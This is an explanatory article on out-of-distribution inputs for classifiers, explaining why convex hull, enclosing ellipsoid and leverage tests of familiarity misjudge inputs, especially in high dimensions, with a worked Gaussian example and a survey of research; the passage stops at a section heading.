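# Out-of-distribution inputs that are more typical than the training data, and why the convex hull test fails for classifiers

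## Classifiers, training data and the idea of an unfamiliar input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most current classifiers for images, sound and text are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples called training data. In use, a classifier also receives inputs from sources that the training data did not cover, such as scans from another hospital's machine or pictures of an object not on its list. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD).

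Much of the research on out-of-distribution inputs aims to detect them before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. One intuitive method is to mark out the region that the training data occupy and treat any input outside it as unfamiliar. The region may be the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, or the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. Either way, an input can fall outside the region because it shows the distinguishing features of its class more strongly than any training example does, and the method then treats an easy case as unfamiliar.

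### From an input to a probability

In a neural network classifier, all the layers except the last turn the raw input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The space of all such vectors is the feature space, which usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions in real networks. The last layer is linear. For each class, it multiplies the features by learned weights and adds up the products and a constant to get a score called the logit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also divides classifiers into a feature extractor and a classification layer, because most methods for detecting OOD inputs use either the features or the logits.

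The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. With two classes A and B, and z for a logit:

p(A) = exp z(A) / [exp z(A) + exp z(B)]

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, because exponentials grow fast. The softmax also divides all of the probability among the listed classes and leaves none for "none of these", so a cat–dog classifier given a picture of an airplane still produces two probabilities that add up to one.

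Dividing p(A) by p(B) cancels the sum in the denominator. The logarithm of the ratio is then just the difference between the two logits. With x for the feature vector, w for a class's weights and b for its constant:

log [p(A) / p(B)] = z(A) − z(B) = [w(A) − w(B)] · x + b(A) − b(B)

This quantity is the log-odds for A against B, and it is linear in the features. A step of a given length and direction therefore changes it by the same amount from any starting point. Along a direction that favours A, the log-odds keep rising at a constant rate, even past the last training point.

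The network's log-odds are linear because of how it is built, but the *true* log-odds, in the population that supplies the data, may not be. They are linear if the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes have the same covariance, meaning that the spread in any given direction is the same for every class. This case is called linear discriminant analysis, and *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (Lakkapragada, 2026) gives the formula. The supplement to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that the resulting probabilities have the same form as a softmax classifier's. Other distributions can also give linear log-odds, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains.

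A linear rule can still have the wrong slope. Lakkapragada simulated two classes whose features followed exponential distributions, then compared a model that assumed exponential distributions with one that assumed Gaussians. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 69.2% and 68.9%. But the average gap between a model's predicted probability and how often it was right was 2.4 percentage points for the exponential model and 5.8 for the Gaussian one. Good accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right, even on that data.

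### Distribution, support and sample

"Outside the training data" can mean several things, because "the training data" can refer to a distribution, its support or a sample from it. A distribution assigns probabilities to everything that a source of data can produce. Its support is the part of the space where the source can produce data. A sample is a finite list of points that the source did produce. The support can be much larger than the region a sample covers. For example, the support of a Gaussian distribution is the entire space, because its density gets very small far from the centre but never reaches zero, yet any sample from it lies within a bounded region.

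Papers do not always distinguish a distribution's support from the sample drawn from it. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) first describes out-of-support inputs as lying where the training density is zero, then defines them by the range of the training points. A Gaussian source has positive density everywhere, so no input meets the first condition, even though every input outside that range meets the second.

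The convex hull is a property of the training sample, not of the distribution it came from. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, observe that any training set, however large, is finite and so has a hull, and they define extrapolation as prediction outside it. They imagine a medical model whose training patients were between 25 and 60 years old. A patient of 65 is outside the hull. A Hispanic patient of 50 is also outside it, though less obviously, if the Hispanic patients in the data were all between 30 and 40. Both could come from the same population as the training patients, and Yousefzadeh and Cao state that being outside the hull does not make an input OOD.

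### Two kinds of shift

Whether an input is OOD depends on its source. Under the usual definition, which *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates, new data are OOD if the distribution of inputs and labels in deployment differs from the one in training.

An input's position relative to the training distribution does not determine which distribution it came from. An input can fall in a sparse region of the training distribution even when no shift has occurred, which is why Li and colleagues distinguish outlier detection from OOD detection. The distribution can also shift while every input stays ordinary. The lecture notes *Distribution shift* by Wong (2022) describe a collection of pet photographs that goes from half dogs to nine-tenths dogs, where any one of the new photographs could have come from the old collection.

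Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their members look different. Wong's example is a cat–dog classifier moved from a place where people photograph cats indoors to one where they photograph them outdoors. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. In semantic shift, inputs come from new classes, like the airplane above, so no label on the list is correct. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. For example, a vision system trained on daylight images without bicycles may encounter a bicycle in daylight, familiar objects at night, or a bicycle at night.

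Under covariate shift, developers usually want a classifier to still answer correctly, whereas under semantic shift it should decline to answer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most work on OOD detection addresses semantic shift. Some researchers use the term OOD only for new classes, while others also include changes of style, context or domain; *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) records both usages. The broader usage fits the definition by source and allows an OOD input to have a correct label.

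### A two-dimensional example

In a simple example, the feature space has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and there are two equally common classes. The feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution centred at (3,0) for class A and at (−3,0) for class B, with variance 1 in every direction. The training data consist of 100 points from each class.

The logarithm of such a Gaussian's density is, up to a constant, minus half the squared distance from its centre. The true log-odds for A are therefore:

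½[(x₁ + 3)² + x₂²] − ½[(x₁ − 3)² + x₂²] = 6x₁

The squared terms cancel, and x₂ disappears. Suppose the classifier has learned exactly this rule, with logits of 3x₁ for A and −3x₁ for B. Its probabilities are then the true ones, so a badly fitted network can't be the reason if a familiarity test fails on this example. The softmax saturates quickly, with confidence in A rising from 50% at x₁ = 0 to about 95% at x₁ = 0.5 and above 99.7% at x₁ = 1, which is still well short of the centre of class A.

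There are three test inputs. The outward input, (7,0), lies beyond the centre of A, in the direction away from B. The sideways input, (3,4), lies to one side of the centre of A, at right angles to that direction. Both are exactly 4 units from the centre of A. The midpoint input, (0,0), lies halfway between the classes.

| Input | Position | Log-odds for A | Probability of B | Pooled hull and ellipse, typical draw |
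|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | (7,0) | 42 | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | outside both |
| Sideways | (3,4) | 18 | about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | outside both |
| Midpoint | (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | inside both |

The last column depends only slightly on which training points are drawn. Among 100 points from class A, the largest x₁ is typically about 5.5, and the chance that any of them reaches 7 is about 0.3%. Every point in the pooled hull, the hull of all 200 points together, is a weighted average of training points, so its x₁ cannot exceed the largest x₁ among them. The outward input is therefore outside the hull if no training point reaches x₁ = 7. Similarly, the sideways input is usually outside because the largest x₂ among the 200 points is typically about 2.7 and exceeds 4 in fewer than 1% of training sets. The smallest enclosing ellipse is larger than the hull, but it usually reaches only to about 6 along the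 first axis and excludes both inputs.

The midpoint is inside the pooled hull because the hull spans the gap between the two clusters, but few training points are near it. On average, only four or five of the 200 have an x₁ between −1 and 1. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) calls this a major limitation of hull methods, since a hull can include large regions with no training data.

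### From unfamiliar to untrustworthy

The convex hull test matters because people use it to judge whether a model's predictions are reliable. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of models that predict the properties of materials, describes samples inside the convex hull of the training data as in-distribution and those outside it as out-of-distribution, where predictions are often more uncertain and less accurate. The review also lists the hull's weaknesses in high dimensions. Chemists use a similar concept, the applicability domain, which is the range of inputs over which they expect a model's predictions to be reliable. According to *Predicting rejection of emerging contaminants through RO membrane filtration*, OECD guidance accepts predictions as reliable only for chemicals within that domain.

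Those models predict quantities. For classifiers, the warning is based on cases where they were confident and wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They also found that confidence tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ones, but they cautioned against treating a softmax probability as the chance of being right. Yousefzadeh and Cao deny that being outside the hull makes an input OOD, but they still advise more caution there, citing evidence that both people and models make more mistakes when they extrapolate.

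Learning theory gives little reason to trust a classifier on unfamiliar inputs. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a guarantee that carries over from training to a shifted distribution, provided that nothing common in the new data was very rare in training. It acknowledges that most cases of practical interest fail this condition, since the new data may include points that could never have occurred in training. In the running example, suppose a new source produces feature vectors that scatter evenly around (7,0). Half of them have an x₁ above 7, compared with fewer than 2 in 100,000 under the training distribution. A guarantee that depends on the overlap between the two distributions is almost no use here, so any case for trusting the classifier has to rest on something else, such as what the features measure.

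Put together, the reasoning has three steps:

1. An input outside the region of the training data is OOD.
2. A classifier is unreliable on OOD inputs.
3. So users should distrust a classifier's answer on any input outside the region of the training data.

If the outward input comes from that new source and the relation between features and classes stays the same, the input is OOD by covariate shift, as its position outside the hull suggested. The classifier assigns it to class A, with about a 6 in 10 quintillion chance of being wrong. This is evidence against the premise that a classifier is unreliable on OOD inputs.

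## The convex hull and the smallest enclosing ellipsoid as tests of familiarity

Users who want to distrust every input outside the region of the training data need an exact boundary for that region. The simplest candidate is the bounding box, which runs from the smallest to the largest training value of each feature. The box can have large empty corners. In a tutorial from SAS, a statistical software company, 14 points with two features form a rough triangle, with no data near the lower-left corner of their box. The convex hull excludes such corners. The smallest enclosing ellipsoid excludes some of them but can extend past the box elsewhere.

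Three training points, (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6), are enough to compare the convex hull with the smallest enclosing ellipse. The hull is the triangle with those corners. Adding training points inside the triangle would change neither the hull nor the ellipse.

### Deciding whether a point is in the hull

Write t₁, …, tₙ for the training points, d for the number of features and x for the new input. The hull test looks for weights λ₁, …, λₙ that satisfy:

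λ₁t₁ + … + λₙtₙ = x,  λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1,  every λᵢ ≥ 0

This is a linear feasibility problem, meaning a linear programme with constraints but nothing to minimise. For the input (4,3), the equations require weights of 4/6 on (6,0) and 3/6 on (0,6). These add up to more than one, so the weight on (0,0) would have to be −1/6. Negative weights are not allowed, so (4,3) is outside the hull, though it is inside the bounding box.

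When no valid weights exist, there is always a direction a in which x lies further out than every training point:

a · x > a · tᵢ for every i

A flat surface perpendicular to a separates x from the data. Valid weights and a separating direction cannot both exist, because the weights would make a · x a weighted average of the values a · tᵢ, which cannot exceed them all. For (4,3), the direction (1,1) gives 7, while the training points give at most 6. In the running example, the direction (1,0) separates the outward input from the data, with a value of 7 against a typical maximum of 5.5.

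To find how far an input is outside the hull, one can minimise ½‖λ₁t₁ + … + λₙtₙ − x‖² over the same weights. This quadratic programme has no false minima in which a solver could get stuck. The point of the triangle nearest to (4,3) is (3.5, 2.5), about 0.71 away, and the step from there to (4,3) points in the separating direction (1,1). *A Relaxation Algorithm for Estimating the Domain of Validity* (Pelillo, 1996) solved this programme with a small neural network. The psychologist Pierre Courrieu had proposed the distance two years earlier and called it "exteriority".

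None of these methods needs a description of the hull, which can be enormous. For n points in d dimensions, the number of flat faces can grow like n to the power d/2, with the exponent rounded down (Joswig, Kaluba and Ruff, 2020, *Geometric Disentanglement by Random Convex Polytopes*). For 1,000 points in 20 dimensions, this is on the order of 10³⁰ faces. Statisticians had long defined extrapolation by the hull, but the political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, found no applications with more than a variable or two. They used the linear programme instead, which took seconds even with very many variables. They later discovered that a little-known 1986 note had offered a related solution.

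Another problem with the hull is that it is flat, with no volume, when there are more features than training points. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda conclude in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) that computing it is then useless, because almost every new point falls outside.

### The smallest enclosing ellipsoid

An ellipsoid with centre c is the set of points x that satisfy (x − c)ᵀM(x − c) ≤ 1, where the matrix M sets its shape and size. Its volume is proportional to 1/√(det M), so the smallest enclosing ellipsoid solves:

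minimise −log det M, subject to (tᵢ − c)ᵀM(tᵢ − c) ≤ 1 for every i

The problem is convex when written in terms of the square root of M, and it has a single solution unless the training points all lie in a flat subspace. Post's *Minimum Spanning Ellipsoids* gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of points. Once c and M are known, testing an input takes one evaluation of the formula.

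For the three training points, with u and v as the coordinates, the smallest ellipse is:

(u − 2)² + (u − 2)(v − 2) + (v − 2)² ≤ 12

The left side equals 12 at each training point. At (4,3) it is 7, so this input is inside the ellipse but outside the hull. At (5,5) it is 27, so this input is outside both, although it is inside the bounding box.

The ellipsoid is convex and contains every training point, so it always contains the hull. An input outside the ellipsoid is therefore outside the hull too, but an input outside the hull may still be inside the ellipsoid. A theorem that Fritz John published in 1948 limits how much bigger the ellipsoid can be. In d dimensions, the ellipsoid fits inside the hull if it is shrunk towards its centre by a factor of d. A triangle reaches this limit, because the half-size ellipse touches the middle of each side. The full ellipse has 2.4 times the triangle's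 area. In 1,000 dimensions the theorem allows a factor of 1,000 in every direction, so the two tests can give different results over a very large region.

The ellipsoid is closely related to Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction. With mean m and covariance matrix S, the squared distance is:

D²(x) = (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)

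The smallest enclosing ellipsoid is the set of points with D² ≤ d when m and S are computed with particular weights on the training points. Training points that are not on the boundary get zero weight, so a few extreme points determine the whole region. By contrast, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which researchers also use as an OOD score, weights every training point equally.

Equal weights also appear in leverage, a quantity from linear regression. The leverage of an input, h(x), gives the variance of the model's prediction there as a multiple of the noise variance in the training data. For a model with a constant term:

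h(x) = 1/n + D²(x)/(n − 1)

In 1979 the statistician Dennis Cook used leverage to define the region that a regression's data cover. Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data*, describe Cook's region as the smallest convex set containing the data, which is the convex hull. But their rule, that the leverage h(x) must not exceed the largest leverage of any training point, describes an ellipsoid around the mean. Every point in the hull satisfies this rule, and so do many points outside it.

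The difference changes the result in the running example. When both classes are pooled, the mean is near (0,0). The variance is about 1 along the second axis and about 10 along the first, where the gap between the classes adds 9 to the variance of 1 within each class. The outward input has a D² of 4.9 and the sideways input 16.9, while the largest value among the 200 training points is typically about 9.5. The leverage rule therefore rejects only the sideways input and accepts the outward one, which is outside both the hull and the smallest enclosing ellipse. It accepts the outward input because the gap between the classes stretches the rule's ellipse along the line that joins them. A developer who reports that an input is "outside the training data" should say which of these regions was used.

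### One outlier, and one hull per class

Suppose we add an outlier at (12,12), perhaps from a faulty measurement, to the three training points. The hull's area grows from 18 to 72. The smallest enclosing ellipse becomes (u − 6)² − (u − 6)(v − 6) + (v − 6)² ≤ 36, which has three times the area of the old one.

| Input | Bounding box | Hull | Ellipse | Hull with outlier | Ellipse with outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
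| (4,3) | inside | outside | inside | inside | inside |
| (5,5) | inside | outside | outside | inside | inside |
| (3,−1) | outside | outside | inside | outside | outside |

An extra point can only enlarge the hull, which here gains a wedge that reaches the outlier. King and Zeng assume that analysts remove outliers first. If they don't, some extrapolations will be mistaken for interpolations, but any input outside the enlarged hull is also outside the original. The same isn't true of the ellipse, which moves and changes shape to fit the outlier. The input (3,−1) was inside the original ellipse and is just outside the new one. The ellipse now also contains (11,6), which is outside the new hull and more than 6 units from any training point.

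A classifier's training data can be enclosed in one pooled hull or in a separate hull for each class. Separate hulls don't cover the gap between the classes. In the running example, no training point from either class crosses the line x₁ = 0 in about three out of four draws of the training set, and in all of those draws the midpoint is outside both class hulls. The outward and sideways inputs usually remain outside too. Separate hulls therefore correct the pooled hull's error of including the midpoint, but they still usually exclude the outward input.

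### What the tests were built to detect

The tests come from regression, where a model predicts a quantity and the analyst rarely knows the true form of the relationship. Bruwer and Hattingh, in *Constrained Regression Models for Optimization and Forecasting*, treated the hull of the data as the researcher's "area of experience" and used linear programming to keep their use of the model inside it. Brooks, Carroll and Verdini (1988), in *Characterizing the domain of a regression model*, compared the hull with several common estimates of where a regression applies and gave a simple procedure for classifying new inputs as interpolation or extrapolation.

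King and Zeng described what can go wrong outside the convex hull. If a linear model implies that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, it also implies that 50 more years add $50,000. Nothing in the calculation shows that the second figure is absurd, and neither does a confidence interval, because it is computed on the assumption that the model is right. A straight line and a curve may fit the observed data equally well but diverge beyond them.

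They call this problem model dependence and define it as the difference at x between the predictions of two models, g₁ and g₂, that fit the data about equally well. Let x* be a central point of the data, where the two models nearly agree, and suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. Going from x to x* along one model and back along the other gives:

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ |g₁(x) − g₁(x*)| + |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)| + |g₂(x*) − g₂(x)|

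The middle term is close to zero and the slopes limit the other two, so the difference is at most about (L₁ + L₂)‖x − x*‖. This bound grows in proportion to the distance from the data.

The bound depends on distance from the data, and the hull matters only because points outside it are generally further away. King and Zeng acknowledge exceptions, such as a point in an empty area in the middle of the hull. They therefore recommend also measuring the distance from the input to each training point. To calculate this distance, they divide the difference in each variable by that variable's range and average the results.

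Their main application was the effect of democracy, a popular question in political science. Asking what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 requires extrapolation, because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada closely enough. The same question about Poland in 1990 is inside the hull. They then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy, and vice versa, which gave 5,814 hypothetical cases. Only 28.4% fell inside the hull, so most answers to this question depend heavily on the choice of model.

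In ecology, Conn and colleagues tested a leverage-like region on simulated wildlife surveys. In one simulation, where sampling was concentrated near a base camp, the model overestimated the number of animals by 57% across the whole area but by 16% within the region. The boundary is also useful when a computer searches for the input with the best predicted outcome, since the search may favour inputs where the prediction is wrong. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, add a hull constraint to keep such searches close to the training data.

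Chemists adopted these methods partly for legal reasons. Since 2007, European law has allowed companies to use model predictions in place of some missing laboratory data on a chemical, if they can show that the model is valid. A defined applicability domain is one of the OECD's five requirements for such a model. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues compared bounding boxes, hulls, distances and density estimates for this purpose in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (2012). QSAR models predict a chemical's properties from its structure. A common rule is to distrust a prediction if the leverage exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of model parameters. In the running example p is 3 and the limit is 0.045, so the outward input passes at 0.030 and the sideways input fails at 0.090.

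Sahigara and colleagues also compared prediction errors inside and outside each domain, and treated smaller errors outside as a sign that the domain was badly defined. The field has not settled on a method since. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025) found no explicit domain in about 37% of the thyroid disruption models it covered. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* (2026) still combines a bounding box with leverage.

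Neural network researchers took up the question in the early 1990s. Two chemical engineers, Kramer and Leonard, had reported that networks behaved anomalously when diagnosing faults. Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, replied that the networks were mismatched to the task rather than deficient, because some applications require extrapolation as well as interpolation. Courrieu then called the hull of the training points a network's "domain of validity". According to Pelillo, Courrieu's experiments showed that errors increased with distance from the hull, although being inside or close to it did not guarantee a correct answer. Sarle, who maintained a neural network FAQ, used a stricter definition, under which interpolation requires nearby training cases more or less all around the input, so the midpoint would hardly count as interpolation.

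### A dependent prediction can still be right

Model dependence means that the data do not determine the prediction, but the prediction can still be correct. For example, the prediction for the outward input is both highly model dependent and correct.

Suppose the outermost class A point in the training set has x₁ = 5.5. The running example's classifier gives log-odds of 6x₁ for A. A second classifier gives the same log-odds until they reach 8, holds them there until x₁ = 5.5, and then lowers them by 6 per unit, so its slope is never steeper than the original's. The two are practically indistinguishable on the training data, because log-odds of 8 already mean a probability above 99.9% for A, and the total log-likelihoods of the 200 labels differ by only about 0.03. At (7,0), however, the original gives log-odds of 42 for A and the second classifier gives −1, so the second predicts class B.

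No check against the training labels would show which model to use there. The original model is right because the example specifies that the data come from two Gaussian classes with equal variance. A developer with a real classifier would need comparable knowledge about the source of the data, for instance that a feature keeps the same meaning at higher values. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, King and Zeng prefer their checks whenever a researcher is not certain of the model's form, because the checks test the effect of modelling assumptions instead of taking them as given. This is a good reason to run the hull test. But when an input fails the test, the developer needs a reason to believe the model at that input, and in some cases there is one.

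Replacing the hull with the model's uncertainty doesn't avoid the problem. Conn and colleagues extended Cook's rule beyond linear regression by using the variance of the model's predictions in place of leverage. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) warns that this can hide extrapolation when the outcome is yes or no. The variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and it shrinks to zero as p approaches one. In the running example it is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ at the outward input. The second figure is accurate only because the classifier's form is correct, and a network with the wrong form could give an equally tiny variance.

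### Making the hull usable

Joswig and colleagues replaced the exact hull with an approximation they call a random polytope descriptor. They wanted each class to occupy a bounded region, with everything outside those regions treated as OOD. A linear classifier instead assigns unbounded regions to most classes, which can help it generalise if every input belongs to a known class, but also leaves more room for OOD inputs and deliberate attacks.

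The method draws m random directions and, in each one, places a flat boundary at the furthest training point of a class. The region inside all m boundaries contains the hull and fits it more closely as m grows. Checking an input takes m dot products. To handle outliers, the method can place each boundary at the second- or third-furthest point instead. An input's score is the factor by which the region must expand from a central point to reach it, so inputs that score above 1 are outside. With 6,000 points in 20 dimensions, building the region took less than three seconds on a laptop processor, and scoring an input took less than a millisecond.

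They tested the descriptors on the features of autoencoders, networks that learn to compress images and reconstruct them. The score separated a class from the rest better than distance to the class mean did for nine of the ten classes of handwritten digits and six of the ten classes of clothing. They also gave digits to networks trained only on clothing. The digits scored clearly higher than the clothing with a standard autoencoder, but fell almost entirely within the clothing regions with a variational autoencoder, whose training pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution. So whether the test works can depend on how the network arranges its features.

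*Tighten The Lasso* (Itai, Bar Ilan and Lazebnik, 2025) uses the hull's volume to find anomalies within a data set. The method looks for a subset with many points and a small hull by maximising the number of points minus λ times the hull's volume, where λ sets the trade-off. In practice, it removes points one at a time until a removal no longer shrinks the hull much. Across ten data sets, it did better than five of seven established methods, but not better than Isolation Forest or Local Outlier Factor.

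Both methods make the hull more practical without changing what it measures. In the running example, a descriptor for class A would give the outward and sideways inputs similar scores, well above 1, because both are 4 units from the centre of a round cluster. Trimming extreme points as likely errors also discards the clearest examples of class A, because the training points furthest in the direction (1,0) have the highest log-odds for that class.

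## Why ordinary test data fall outside the hull in high dimensions

In two dimensions, the hull test rarely flags ordinary data. In the running example, a new point from class A falls outside the hull of that class's 100 training points about 9% of the time. In a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, this false-alarm rate is usually close to 100%, so being outside the hull is no longer evidence that an input is OOD.

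### Counting the corners

The false-alarm rate depends on how many of the data points are corners of their own hull. Draw N + 1 points independently from one distribution, and treat one of them as the new input and the other N as the training set. The new input is outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all N + 1 points. Because every point comes from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be a corner, so:

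P(new input is outside) = (expected number of corners among N + 1 points) / (N + 1)

This is Efron's identity. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) derives it for points spread uniformly over a ball. The argument uses only the symmetry between the points, called exchangeability, so it also works for other continuous distributions. In the running example, the hull of 101 points from class A has about nine corners on average, which gives the 9%. Developers can use the same idea to estimate the false-alarm rate without knowing the distribution. They test each training point against the hull of the others and calculate the share that falls outside.

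In high dimensions, a new point almost always lies outside the convex hull of the training points, even when it comes from the same distribution. Suppose that the training points and a new input x come from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, with variance 1 in each of 512 dimensions. The input x is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in some direction, and the direction of x itself works. The product x · x is a sum of 512 squares and comes to about 512. For a training point t, x · t is a sum of 512 terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so it typically lies within about 23 of zero. Even the largest of a million such products is only about 110.

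With N training points in d dimensions, the largest product is about √(2d ln N). It reaches x · x, which is about d, only when N is roughly e^(d/2).

Bonnet and colleagues use an inequality by Wagner and Welzl to limit the chance that a point falls inside the hull, for any continuous distribution. With N training points in d dimensions, this chance is at most the chance of getting d or more heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 1,000 training points in 600 dimensions, the bound is less than one in a billion. For most familiar distributions, the actual chance is far below the bound.

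### How many training points would be enough

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used a result of this kind to argue that current networks almost always extrapolate. Like Yousefzadeh and Cao, they call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation. They quote a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball, which they attribute to a 1988 paper by Bárány and Füredi. As they state it, when d grows, the chance that a fresh point is inside the hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. The threshold is about 67 million points in 64 dimensions and about 2 × 10⁷⁴ in 512.

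Bárány and Füredi's original theorem concerns a different event, that all N points are corners of their own hull. They proved that this becomes almost certain for N slightly below 2^(d/2) and almost impossible for N slightly above it. This implies the half of the quoted version about smaller N, because if all the points are corners, a fresh point is outside the hull of the others. But it doesn't imply the half about larger N, since a single point inside the hull of the rest violates the condition even if all the others are corners.

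Bonnet and colleagues give the correct threshold for a new point. If the number of points N grows with the dimension d like (d/2c)^(d/2) for a constant c, the chance that the new point is inside the hull tends to e^(−c). For an even chance, c is about 0.69, which gives about 10⁵³ points in 64 dimensions. With only 67 million points, the formula gives a chance of about one in 80 million.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) confirms that it is about e^(d/2) for Gaussian points, as the argument from x · x suggests. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid showed that it is about 2.14^d for points spread uniformly over a cube, a result surveyed in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis, 2022).

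| Distribution | Training points needed | In 64 dimensions | In 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, threshold as quoted | 2^(d/2)/d | 7 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷⁴ |
| Gaussian | e^(d/2) | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹¹¹ |
| Cube | 2.14^d | 10²¹ | 10¹⁶⁹ |
| Ball, even chance of being inside | (d/1.39)^(d/2) | 10⁵³ | 10⁶⁵⁷ |

These formulas are asymptotic and can be far off for small d. A blog post with the same title as the paper by Balestriero and colleagues, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, reproduces the paper's simulations and reports that in seven dimensions, about 250 Gaussian points are needed for an even chance that a new point falls inside their hull. The Gaussian formula gives 33, and the quoted threshold, which the post applies to Gaussian points, gives fewer than two. The mistake in the quoted theorem therefore understates how many points are needed, and correcting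 it strengthens the paper's conclusion.

### Experiments on images

Real images are neither Gaussian nor uniform, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR contains small colour photographs, and ImageNet's training set contains about a million larger photographs. They first reduced the number of pixels, either by cropping a patch from the centre of each image or by shrinking the whole image. In both cases, the share of test images inside the training hull fell roughly exponentially as they added pixels, and it was negligible long before they reached the full image.

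Because training organises a network's features by class, test images might be more likely to fall inside the hull of the training images in feature space. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet18, an 18-layer image network already trained to classify ImageNet. It computes 512 features for each image, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

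| Collection | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding the remaining features cannot raise these shares. A point inside the hull in all 512 features is also inside it in any 30 of them, because the same weights reproduce it. The figures also fit the Gaussian threshold, which is about 3.3 million points for 30 dimensions, more than any of the three training sets contained.

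Training did not reliably bring test images into the hull. When Balestriero and colleagues replaced the network with a random linear projection of the pixels, 22% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull in 30 dimensions, compared with 1% for the trained features. For MNIST, the figures were 0% for the projection and 14% for the trained features, although the 14% varied by about 12 points between trials.

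### Why a curved surface does not help

A common objection is that images only appear to be high-dimensional. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and natural images may lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, that takes far fewer variables to describe. That number of variables is called the intrinsic dimension. If it determined whether new images fall inside the hull, a modest training set might be enough to contain them.

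The hull, however, consists of weighted averages of the training points, so it fills in the straight lines between them and cuts across any bend in a curved surface. Points on a straight line and points on a circle both have intrinsic dimension 1, because one number is enough to locate a point on either. On the line, only the two end points are corners of the hull, and a fresh point is outside the hull of 100 others with probability 2/101, or about 2%. On the circle, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon with every sample point as a corner, so a fresh point is always outside it.

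How often new points fall outside the hull depends on the dimension of the data's affine span, which is the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. The line's span has one dimension, but the circle's has two because the circle bends. Placing the line in a space with 512 coordinates doesn't change which of its points are in the hull, because any weights on the training points that give a new point's position along the line also give the right value for every coordinate.

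Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When they drew points from a one-dimensional curve that bent through all d dimensions, the number of training points needed to give a new point a fixed chance of falling inside their convex hull grew exponentially with d, as it did for a full d-dimensional Gaussian. When they confined a Gaussian to a flat four-dimensional subspace, the number stayed the same regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space.

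The number of points needed doesn't always grow exponentially with dimension, though. Bonnet and colleagues consider data that take only d + 1 values, at the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. After about d ln d draws, or roughly 3,200 in 512 dimensions, there is a 37% chance that every corner has appeared, in which case the hull contains everything the source can produce. The span determines how many dimensions the hull has to fill, but the shape of the distribution also affects how many points this takes. ResNet18's features, at least, were closer to the Gaussian case than to the simplex.

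### How far outside the test images are

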